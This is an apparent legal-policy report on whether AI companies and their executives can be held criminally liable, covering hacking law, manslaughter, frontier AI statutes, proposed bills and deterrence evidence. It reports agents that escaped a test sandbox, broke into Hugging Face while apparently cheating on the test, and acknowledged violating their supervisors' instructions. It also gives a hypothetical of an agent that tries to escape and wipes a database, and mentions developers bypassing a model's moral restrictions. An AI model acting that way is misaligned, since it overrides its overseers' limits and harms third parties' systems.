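Two federal prosecutions show what evidence of intent looks like. In 2018 prosecutors charged seven people who had created or managed Backpage, a website full of advertisements for prostitution. According to Just Security, staff had edited advertisements to disguise what was for sale and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more, including a co-founder, Michael Lacey, who was convicted only of money laundering. Prosecutors had earlier charged the delivery company FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings. But FedEx had treated the pharmacies like any other customer, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial.

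Most AI companies resemble FedEx more than Backpage, but an executive who advertised a chatbot to fraudsters and had engineers tune it to write convincing scam emails would be much easier to convict. New York also has a lesser offence, criminal facilitation, for someone who believes they are probably helping a person who plans a crime. This still requires a belief about a particular person, which an executive might have if the safety team had reported a user's plans and asked permission to close the account.

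### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on computers with little human direction, broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills with some safeguards turned down, inside a closed environment with one restricted link to the outside. The agents found a flaw in that link and used it to reach the internet. They took about 17,000 actions in under two days, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that they were trying to cheat on the test.

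A human who did what the agents did would probably have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The table shows the mental state that three of the Act's offences require.

| Offence | Mental state for the entry or transmission | Mental state for the damage |
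|---|---|---|
| Entering a computer without permission and obtaining information | Intentional | No damage required |
| Sending a program or command that does damage | Knowing | Intentional |
| Entering a computer without permission and damaging it | Intentional | Reckless |

Cohen and colleagues, who are defence lawyers, think the offence in the last row might cover a company that switches off an agent's safeguards and leaves it able to reach the internet. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread through thousands of computers, though he had not meant to damage them. They also cite a civil case in which Porsche sent its cars a software update that caused faults.

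These precedents are weak support for a charge because recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the accused must still have entered the computer intentionally. Morris wrote his program to get into other people's machines, and Porsche meant to access its customers' cars. OpenAI's testers intended the agents to break into something, but only inside a test that the company controlled. A prosecutor would have to argue that intent to attack a permitted target also covers a forbidden one. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

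On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon's site for customers. The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). If criminal courts follow this ruling, executives will be safer from prosecution when a customer sends an agent to a website it isn't allowed to access. The ruling would protect them less in an internal test, where the company's own staff are the users. But the Amazon case differs from OpenAI's test because the customer had chosen the website, while OpenAI's testers never chose Hugging Face.

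If no employee committed the offence, the company cannot be held liable for it under respondeat superior either. It is therefore possible that nobody is criminally liable for the break-in. In June 2026, President Donald Trump had ordered the Justice Department to prioritise cases against people who use AI for hacking, but an executive order cannot remove the need to prove intent. Mishcon de Reya sees a similar gap in Britain, whose Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and asks whether releasing a dangerous system recklessly or negligently should be an offence.

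An executive who approves the next such test will be in a weaker legal position. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests, because somebody had left the test environments connected to the internet. Executives can no longer claim that such an escape is unimaginable. Their awareness of the risk would help prosecutors prove recklessness, but they would still have to prove an intentional entry under the hacking law. If the escaped agents disabled a hospital's equipment and a patient died, prosecutors could bring a manslaughter charge instead.

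### When an AI system contributes to a death

Manslaughter does not require intent to harm, so prosecutors could charge an executive who recklessly released a system that killed someone. They would have trouble proving that the executive was reckless and that the system caused the death.

In May 2023 Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Jurors might find the statement damning, but it is poor evidence of recklessness about a particular release because it concerned future AI in general. Even a specific warning was not enough to bring the managers of the chewing-gum factory to trial. An internal test would be much better evidence, especially if it showed the model helping users who said they wanted to kill someone and the executive had rejected an affordable fix.

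In a case like Florida's, the gunman's decision to shoot also comes between the company's conduct and the deaths. A deliberate crime by another person often, but not always, breaks the chain of causation. After Ethan Crumbley killed four pupils at his Michigan school in 2021, prosecutors charged his parents with involuntary manslaughter. They had bought him the gun, and on the morning of the shooting they had left him at school after staff showed them his violent drawing. A Michigan appeals court let the case go to trial because a jury could find that the parents should have foreseen the shooting, and in 2024 juries convicted both parents.

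The Crumbleys knew their son and had seen his violent drawing before he carried out the school shooting. An executive who knew only that some users are violent would be much further removed from a killing than they were, but one who had read a user's plans for a massacre and kept the account open to protect revenue would be in a position closer to theirs.

Causation is simpler when an AI agent does the harm itself, because no human criminal comes between the developer and the harm. Just Security compares AI developers to Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose dog killed a neighbour in 2001 and who was eventually convicted of second-degree murder. She had been warned repeatedly, and her two dogs had threatened people or other animals or got out of control about 30 times. If an agent had repeatedly bypassed its restrictions in tests and an executive still put it in charge of a chemical plant,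 a prosecutor could make much the same argument. However, the executive would be further removed from the harm than Knoller, who was holding the dog's lead, and may have relied on engineers who said the problem was fixed.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the reasons for every decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can be a good defence to recklessness. But the same document proves that whoever signed it knew about the risk, so it protects an executive only if the analysis was honest and the precautions were sensible.

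### AI as a medical device

Executives who sell medical AI may be the most exposed under present law. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The misdemeanor used against Park then applies, and it requires no proof of knowledge or injury.

Suppose a company sells software that detects tumours on X-rays. Its engineers replace the model with a new one that needs FDA clearance, and nobody applies for clearance. The company is shipping an unlawful device, and its chief executive could be convicted for failing to prevent this, even if the new model is more accurate.

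General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside this rule. Millions of people ask them about symptoms, but the Act's coverage depends on what the maker intends, and makers usually warn that the answers are not medical advice. Congress also excluded some health software in 2016, including many wellness apps and certain tools whose reasoning a doctor can check. A disclaimer does not settle the question if the company's advertising contradicts it, just as FDA clearance for one use did not protect Acclarent's executives from conviction. An AI company would risk the same charge if it told users not to rely on its chatbot for diagnosis while its sales staff pitched it to hospitals for that purpose.

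The Justice Department may be reluctant to bring such a case after the 2025 order against strict liability prosecutions. If it did bring one, a convicted executive who had not known of the violation would probably be fined or put on probation.

### California's and New York's frontier AI laws

California and New York have passed laws specifically about the most powerful, or "frontier", AI models, but neither would send an executive to prison.

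| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report serious incidents; make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Similar duties, with most incidents reported within 72 hours |
| Who pays | The company | The company |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million for each violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

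These are civil penalties, which a large AI company can easily afford. A published safety plan could still matter in a criminal case. If a company promised to run a certain test before every release and an executive skipped it, prosecutors could use the promise as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in California's law. The law requires reports of incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, but it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, according to KQED. OpenAI did disclose the break-in five days after Hugging Face announced it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the incident shows the need for stronger information-sharing requirements.

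California's older reporting crime, section 387 of the Penal Code, looks more threatening to managers, but it covers only dangers within the authority of an agency on its list, such as the FDA or the federal car-safety regulator. It might therefore apply to a medical AI system or a self-driving car. No agency on the list regulates chatbots in general.

Executives who lie to investors about AI can already be charged with fraud. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he had claimed the app used AI to complete purchases when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand. The case does not involve danger, but a founder who invented safety-test results to attract investors or customers could face the same charges. Uthmeier's civil suit accuses Altman of deceiving the public about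 risks. To convict him of fraud, a prosecutor would have to identify particular false statements and prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he knew they were false.

### Free speech and platform immunity

A chatbot harms people mainly through words, so its maker would probably raise a free speech defence under the First Amendment. OpenAI's reply to Uthmeier points towards this defence, since American law strongly protects the publication of true facts, including dangerous ones.

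The First Amendment defence is weaker when someone uses words to help with a particular crime. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it meant to help criminals. In 2019 Massachusetts's highest court upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. She had told her suicidal boyfriend by phone to get back into a truck that was filling with carbon monoxide. Both cases depended on what a human speaker intended or knew. The First Amendment is therefore unlikely to protect an executive who wanted the crime to happen, though executives who knew nothing about it rarely need that defence.

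A chatbot's output may not even count as speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to rule that it does in an early decision in a lawsuit against Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate fictional people. A mother had sued the company, blaming one of its chatbots for her son's suicide. The parties later settled.

Section 230 also gives internet companies statutory immunity for content that other people provide. It protected Backpage's executives in 2016, when a California judge dismissed state pimping charges against them. Federal prosecutors were still able to charge them two years later because Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law. The immunity is more likely to obstruct a state prosecutor like Uthmeier.

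However, the immunity is poorly suited to chatbots, because OpenAI's own model wrote the answers to Ikner's questions. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would not be protected. A company could reply that its model only rearranges what other people have written. That argument is weak when the answer contains advice that nobody else wrote, but stronger when the chatbot quotes a web page.

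### Convictions in Shanghai

China has already convicted people for what a chatbot wrote. In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai found the two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, guilty of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. Many of the app's users wanted sexual conversations, and examiners who sampled paying users' chats had classed more than a quarter as obscene.

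The developers had built the app on another company's language model. The court found that they had written instructions to bypass the model's moral restrictions, so it treated them as producers of the material even though users had prompted each reply. A higher court heard their appeal in January 2026, but no judgment has been reported.

This case is the nearest thing to a conviction of AI executives over a model's output, but it is of little help in judging liability for accidental harm, because the offence required no injury and the two men had personally set up the app to produce what the law banned. Their conduct was closer to that of Backpage's managers than to Altman's. Most American states would not punish written sexual conversations between an adult and a chatbot.

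### The Paris investigation of X and Grok

French prosecutors are pursuing a much more prominent executive, Elon Musk. They began investigating his social network, X, in January 2025 and searched its Paris offices in February 2026. They summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear. On 6 May they handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to the city's public prosecutor (Parquet de Paris, 2026).

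That step is less than a charge in the American sense. Judges may take it if there is serious or consistent evidence that someone took part in an offence, and they can drop the case afterwards. Judges took this step against Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, in 2024. If Musk and Yaccarino do not appear, the judges can issue a warrant with the same effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

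The prosecutors listed nine sets of suspected offences. Several concern personal data or the way X works. Others concern the publication of sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people, and complicity in possessing sexual images of children. Another is denying crimes against humanity with the help of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Grok's replies can appear publicly on X, so prosecutors can treat them as published by the platform. Florida's case is different because Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT were private.

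French law also makes it easier to convict an accomplice. A person who knowingly helps with a crime can be guilty without wanting it to succeed, so evidence that executives knew of illegal images and kept the service running unchanged would help prosecutors more in France than in Florida. Prosecutors would still have to prove what Musk and Yaccarino each knew and did.

Musk has called the investigation politically motivated. He also welcomed a report that American justice officials had refused to help the French, according to CP24's *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over allegations of child abuse images* (2026). Such a refusal could deprive prosecutors of emails and witnesses in the United States, which they would need to show who made decisions about Grok.

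In June the child-protection charity e-Enfance (2026) joined the case as a civil party. In a forthcoming book, Johanna Brousse, head of the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling in late August for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026). The judges have not announced a decision.

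## What new crimes have been proposed for AI companies and their executives?

Nobody may have committed a crime when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because American hacking law requires an intentional entry and no employee intended one. Several American politicians now want new offences for AI companies, some of which would also apply to executives. Darryl Slabe (2026) suggests another in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. None of the five proposals in the table is known to have become law.

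| Proposal | Who commits the offence | Mental state | Trigger | Defence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (Senate version) | Any person or company | Knowledge or recklessness | Offering the public a chatbot that sexually exploits minors or urges them towards suicide or violence | None specified | Fine of $250,000 per offence |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of AI agents | Operators: knowledge or recklessness. Developers: knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Hacking by an agent | Developers with reasonable safeguards are not liable | Not announced |
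| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person or company | Not specified | Trying to build or deploy superintelligence, or to evade a pause on advanced AI | Not specified | 20 years in prison; for companies, a "corporate death penalty" |
| Florida proposal | Companies | Not specified | An AI product takes part in a crime | Not specified | Fines, and possibly suspension of business in the state |
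| Slabe's offence | The company that developed and deployed the system | None | An AI system does serious harm | The company proves that it took reasonable precautions | Not specified |

### Chatbots and children

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, announced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with another Republican and two Democrats. They were responding to the suicides of minors who had been talking to chatbots, according to Roll Call's *Senators unveil bipartisan chatbot child safety bill* (2025). Much of the bill is civil law, including a ban on "AI companions" (chatbots that simulate a relationship) for anyone under 18, but it would also create two federal crimes. One concerns chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or show them sexual material. The other concerns chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to kill or injure themselves or attack others.

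The bill as introduced made it a crime to "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "poses a risk" of soliciting minors in these ways (U.S. Congress). The replacement text, Hawley's *GUARD Act* (2026), covers only making a chatbot publicly available, and only if the chatbot actually does what the bill forbids. An engineer who helped design the chatbot but had no say in its release therefore faces much less risk of prosecution. The new text also raises the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000.

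The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, describes the criminal penalties as falling on companies, but the bill's text punishes "any person", which in federal law normally includes individuals. A chief executive who ordered a chatbot's release after reading that it had urged teenagers to kill themselves could therefore face a charge. Prosecutors would not have to prove that any child had acted on the chatbot's words, so they would avoid the causation problems of a manslaughter case.

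The bill does not allow a prison sentence, however, so federal law would class the crime as an infraction, which is less serious than a misdemeanor. It is also unclear whether releasing the chatbot would be a single offence or one for each affected child. If it is a single offence, a large company could pay at most $250,000.

After the committee vote, the bill was waiting for the full Senate, according to K-12 Dive, and the Senate is not known to have voted on it since. The companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026), keeps the older "poses a risk" wording and the $100,000 fine.

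### Operators and developers of AI agents

On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The bill distinguishes the operator, who sets an agent to work, from the developer, who built it. Hawley had said two days earlier that companies should be held responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

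*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report, gives the most detailed account of a US Senate bill on liability for AI agents. The bill would make operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking damage that they knowingly or recklessly let an agent cause. A developer would be liable if it had no reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could both bring cases, which would be a change because state prosecutors do not normally enforce federal criminal law.

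If the final text matches this account, prosecutors would no longer have to prove that a human meant to enter the victim's computer. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that lawmakers had written such intent requirements for human offenders. For the worst cases, he recommended a different remedy, which would make developers and deployers strictly liable for serious injuries and deaths from an AI-related cyber incident, according to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

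Murphy said that executives whose products do damage could go to jail. That depends on who counts as a "developer". If the word means only the company that built the agent, prosecutors would still need a separate rule to convict the person who runs the company. The senators have not announced a maximum sentence, but Hawley said the existing criminal penalties for hacking would apply. A first offence of recklessly damaging a computer carries up to five years in prison if it causes a loss of at least $5,000.

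Reports differ on whether the senators have formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had, while LaCasse wrote that they had announced plans to do so.

### Prison for building superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would punish developers before their system had harmed anyone. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced it in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Anyone who tried to violate or evade either measure could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

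The summary defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The second is AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The summary does not mention a mental state. With 20 years in prison at stake, American courts would almost certainly require at least knowledge, for the reasons the Supreme Court gave in *Staples*. But an executive who knew exactly what a system could do would probably not escape liability by arguing that he or she had not considered it superintelligent, because courts generally require knowledge of the facts, not of how the law classifies them.

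Axios reported in early September that it was unclear how much support Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI would get (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Lawmakers formally unveiled the bill on 23 September, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

### Crimes that only the company commits

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called for new criminal penalties on 8 September 2026, during his investigation of OpenAI. The penalties would apply to any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. They would mainly target companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment or safety settings.

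Uthmeier acknowledged that you "can't lock up a company behind bars". *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reports that he suggested heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and possibly a suspension of business in Florida. His office was also looking into how much executives had known about chatbots' behaviour, but he did not propose a new crime for them. Nobody had yet drafted the legislation, and Florida's legislature was not due to consider it before its March session unless someone called a special session.

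Slabe's proposal is more fully worked out. He models it on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, which Parliament created in 2023. A large organisation commits that offence if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. It has to prove this only on the balance of probabilities, the civil standard.

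Under Slabe's version, prosecutors would have to prove that

1. an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by the legislature, and
2. the defendant company developed and deployed that system, whether publicly or only for internal use.

The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe describes this as essentially a negligence offence in which the defendant has to disprove negligence. He justifies reversing the burden of proof by arguing that the company holds the evidence. That argument is fair when the defendant is a large company, but it would be much harder to accept when the defendant is a person facing prison. Slabe does not extend the reversal to individuals, although he once led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia under which company officers face up to 25 years in prison.

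He also would not leave the matter to civil suits, because a victim may choose not to sue. Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing it, which made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. A criminal court could condemn the conduct regardless of what the victim wanted, and could put the company on probation or support an order to withdraw a model.

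### Why not treat the AI as an employee?

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would extend respondeat superior, which makes companies liable for their employees' acts at work, to AI systems instead of creating a new offence. As Slabe describes the idea, the law should treat an AI system's acts as the company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. The company could then be guilty of any existing crime that a human employee would have committed by doing the same thing.

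Slabe's best objection is that, under respondeat superior, a company that had done everything possible to contain an AI agent would be as guilty as one that had done nothing. Judges and prosecutors can be lenient towards the careful company, but it would still have a conviction for hacking.

He also objects that an AI system has no state of mind, while most crimes require one. Diamantis would let courts infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, but Slabe thinks such a pattern may be difficult to prove. That concern is less convincing for agents that leave extensive records. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents acknowledged in messages during the Hugging Face attack that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. A court willing to infer a state of mind from software would have plenty of evidence, but whether it should be willing to is a harder question.

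Slabe points out that prosecutors under his proposal would only have to prove the harm and its connection to the company's AI system, without fitting the system's behaviour to the elements of an existing crime. This makes the offence simpler but much broader. For example, a trading agent might lose its customers' savings through investments that a human broker could lawfully have made. If the threshold for harm were just a sum of money, the developer would have to prove its innocence in a criminal court. A legislature could avoid this by listing the kinds of harm that count, such as deaths or damage to computer systems.

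### One escaped agent under five proposals

Suppose a company is testing how well its new AI agent can hack. The safety lead warns the chief executive in writing that the test environment is connected to the internet and that the agent has already tried to get out. The chief executive lets the test go ahead to avoid delaying the launch. The agent escapes and wipes another company's customer database. No employee intended this, and nobody is hurt.

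| Proposal | Company | Chief executive | Safety lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Probably guilty | Probably guilty, if the final text covers executives | Not guilty, unless she ran the test |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Guilty only if the ban or pause covered the work | Same | Same, if she took part in the work |
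| Florida proposal | Unclear | No penalty proposed | No penalty proposed |
| Slabe's offence | Guilty unless it proves reasonable precautions | Not covered | Not covered |

The GUARD Act does not apply because the company had not released the agent to the public and the case does not involve a minor.

The AI Agent Accountability Act fits these facts best. The company both built and ran the agent, so it could be liable in either role. It was testing whether the agent could hack, so it knew this was possible, and the written warning makes it hard to call the safeguards reasonable. The warning also makes the chief executive's conduct reckless. But whoever started the test most literally "operated" the agent. If that was the safety lead, acting on the chief executive's orders, she knew more about the danger than anyone, and her own warning would be evidence against her. A well-drafted bill would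 define the operator as the person with authority to decide whether the agent runs.

If she had not sent the warning, the chief executive would probably not have been reckless. The company could still be guilty as a developer, because it should have secured the test environment. If the final text also applied that standard to individuals, the chief executive's ignorance might no longer be a defence.

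Under the Sanders and Casar bill, there would be an offence only if the agent was superintelligent, and therefore banned, or if the pause covered the company's work. In either case, the engineers might be as guilty as the chief executive, even if the agent had never escaped or damaged the database.

Uthmeier designed the Florida proposal for chatbots that help human criminals, and it applies when an AI product takes part in a crime. If no human intended an AI agent's break-in, there may have been no crime for the agent to take part in, and the proposal would not apply. Florida could close this gap by covering conduct that would be criminal if a person had done it.

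A court would probably convict the company of Slabe's offence, because the written warning would badly damage its defence. The chief executive who ignored the warning would not face a charge, and shareholders would pay any fine. A legislature could change this by adding an officer clause, and the warning would then be good evidence of at least neglect.

### Are the triggers too vague?

The Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* objects that the bill punishes design choices for merely creating a possibility of harm. This is a strong objection to the original wording, which the House bill keeps, because every competent executive knows that any general-purpose chatbot poses some risk of saying something terrible to a child.

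IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* reports that Hawley called the bill "common sense, targeted, tailored" at the committee meeting. The committee's rewording is a better answer than that description, because the chatbot must now actually solicit or exploit minors. But a company with millions of young users will eventually find a few such conversations in its records. It then arguably knows that its chatbot solicits minors, even if this happens once in ten million conversations and engineers are already working on a fix. The bill should specify how much misconduct is enough for liability, or protect companies that respond promptly.

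The digital-rights group EFF worries more about how companies would react, and expects them to censor whole topics or keep minors out altogether. That is plausible, but the civil penalties for breaking the age-check rules may do more to cause this than the criminal fines, because the US Attorney General could seek up to $250,000 per violation without proving knowledge or recklessness.

Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence is a bigger problem, because people could go to prison over it. Some would say that leading models already match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The words "can easily be modified" might also make a developer guilty for what somebody else could do to its model. The sponsors compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but a nuclear weapon is much easier to define. Sanders replies more broadly that AI companies'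 own leaders admit the technology is escaping their control (TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026)). That is a reason for strict rules, but engineers still wouldn't know which work is a crime.

### Should people go to prison for what they should have known?

Criminal law sometimes imprisons people for negligence, but usually for a short time or after somebody has died. Britain's bank-failure offence, which carries up to seven years, requires that the manager knew of the risk. A five-year sentence for a developer who merely should have known that an AI agent could hack would be severe by comparison.

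Hawley defended the AI Agent Accountability Act at the September hearing by saying that if a company makes a product "in a reckless kind of way" and it shuts down a hospital or a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. That is a good argument for a recklessness offence, but "should have known" is a negligence standard. The senators could resolve this by reserving prison for people who knew of the danger and fining negligent companies.

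The "should have known" test would seldom decide a case against a leading AI company, since these companies test their models for hacking skills and know the results. The dispute would be over whether their safeguards were reasonable. Slabe writes that a responsible company "would have little to worry about", but that depends on engineers agreeing on what counts as reasonable. Until they do, jurors would have to decide what was reasonable after the safeguards have failed.

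### Small developers and open models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run it on their own computer and remove its safeguards. A prosecutor using the AI Agent Accountability Act might argue that safeguards a user can easily remove are not reasonable. If courts agreed, publishing any open-weight model with strong hacking skills could become a crime. The developer would reply that whoever removed the safeguards is the operator and should be held responsible for the damage.

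According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that such models strengthen defences and make AI more transparent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks open models are more likely to have the opposite effect. Neither Hawley nor Murphy is known to have said how their bill would treat a developer if someone else removed its model's safeguards.

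Slabe's offence would also place a heavy burden on developers of open models. It applies to a company that both developed and deployed a system, and public release counts as deployment. If a bank downloaded an open model, removed its safeguards and deployed it, the bank would not be guilty, because it had not developed the model. The original developer would have to prove that its precautions had been reasonable.

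Small companies would also find it harder to pay for the testing and records that such a defence requires. The British fraud offence applies only to large organisations, but Slabe's outline has no such limit. A court could still expect less of a five-person company than of OpenAI, though perhaps not if both had released equally dangerous agents.

Some Republicans have a more general objection. At the September hearing, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China, Roll Call reported. The day before, the White House had announced safety commitments from leading AI companies, which President Donald Trump called "morally binding". Hawley was unimpressed by executives who say their product is out of control and then deny responsibility for it, and he opposed letting the companies write their own rules.

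## Does the threat of prison make products safer, and is it fair?

Senator Murphy's warning that AI executives could go to jail assumes that fear of prison would make them more careful. One argument for this is that an executive cannot pass on a prison sentence, whereas shareholders bear a company's fine and the company may recover some of it through higher prices or lower wages. Sepinwall quotes a newspaper columnist who thought the 2010 explosion of BP's Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed 11 workers, would probably not have happened if prosecutors had charged even one BP executive over an earlier explosion at a Texas refinery.

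Nobody can check that claim, but the threat can work only if executives think a conviction reasonably likely, know what the law requires of them and can change what the company does. The first condition often fails. Even in South Korea, few convicted executives go to prison. Korea Pro's *South Korea's industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026) reports only one immediate prison sentence among 39 executives and managers whose convictions became final in the first half of that year. The chance of prison after a death is lower still, because these figures exclude people who were acquitted or never charged.

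### What the deterrence studies found

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), the fullest review of the evidence, found 265 eligible studies of whether laws, punishments and regulation reduce corporate crime. It reports many of the results as correlations, where one would be a perfect deterrent, zero means no link between a measure and offending, and a negative number means offending was higher where the measure was stronger. The table shows the averages from studies that compared people or companies at a single point in time.

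| Measure | Offending by individuals | Offending by companies |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 0.029 (11 results) | 0.083 (10 results) |
| Regulation, such as inspections | 0.095 (2 results)* | −0.061 (18 results) |
| A combination of measures | 0.096 (5 results)* | 0.114 (6 results)* |

*Statistically significant.

The estimated effect of punishment on individuals was close to zero, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.14, so the studies are compatible with either a modest reduction in crime or a small increase. Combined measures had a larger effect, but a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending. The findings on regulation conflict, because a separate group of eight results, calculated differently, showed a strong deterrent effect on companies.

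In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues reached similar conclusions from 80 results in 58 studies. Only combinations of measures consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies. They thought regular inspections could have a substantial effect if inspectors also educated the industry and cooperated with it. The research organisation 3ie gives the 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues a high confidence rating, but the 2016 review a low one.

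Neither review isolates the effect of sending executives to prison for dangerous products. The category of punishment also includes fines and prosecutions of companies. Almost half the results in the 2014 review concerned pollution and other environmental offences, and only 0.6%, about one result, concerned consumer safety. Studies of individuals also relied more often on people's reports of their own behaviour or intentions, and studies based on such reports tended to find stronger deterrence than studies of official records. Studies that did not control for other influences also tended to find stronger deterrence. The true effect of punishment may therefore be even smaller than the reported averages. But official records miss undetected crimes, which makes deterrence harder to measure.

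The Australian regulation scholar John Braithwaite (*In Search of Donald Campbell*, 2016) welcomed the number of useful studies but thought they had limitations for most of the reviewers' tests. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) set out plans for an updated review, but no finished version is known.

### Deaths before and after the new laws

South Korea offers a rough test because it has threatened company heads with prison over workplace deaths since 2022. Deaths from January to September fell from 510 in 2022 to 366 in 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026), which attributes the latest fall to stricter inspections and greater efforts by employers.

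But deaths were already falling before the law. According to Kang (2022), *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*, they fell from 1,129 in 2011 to 828 in 2021, or about 3% a year, even though the insured workforce grew by a third. From 2022 to 2025, the nine-month total fell from 510 to 457, or slightly under 4% a year. The two sets of figures count deaths differently, but they show no clear change of pace when the law took effect. The sharp fall came in 2026, when deaths dropped by a fifth in one year. Stricter inspections explain that timing better than a four-year-old law does, although the growing number of convictions may also have alarmed employers.

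Changes in the economy make the law's effect harder to judge. Construction deaths fell by 28.6% in 2026, but the industry had been shrinking. Bizhankook, a Korean business news site, reports that the number of construction starts fell by about 24% in 2023 and 6% in 2024. Construction employment fell by less than 3% in total, though, so the slump may explain only part of the drop in deaths. Manufacturing deaths rose by 10.9% in 2026, partly because of a factory fire that killed 14 people.

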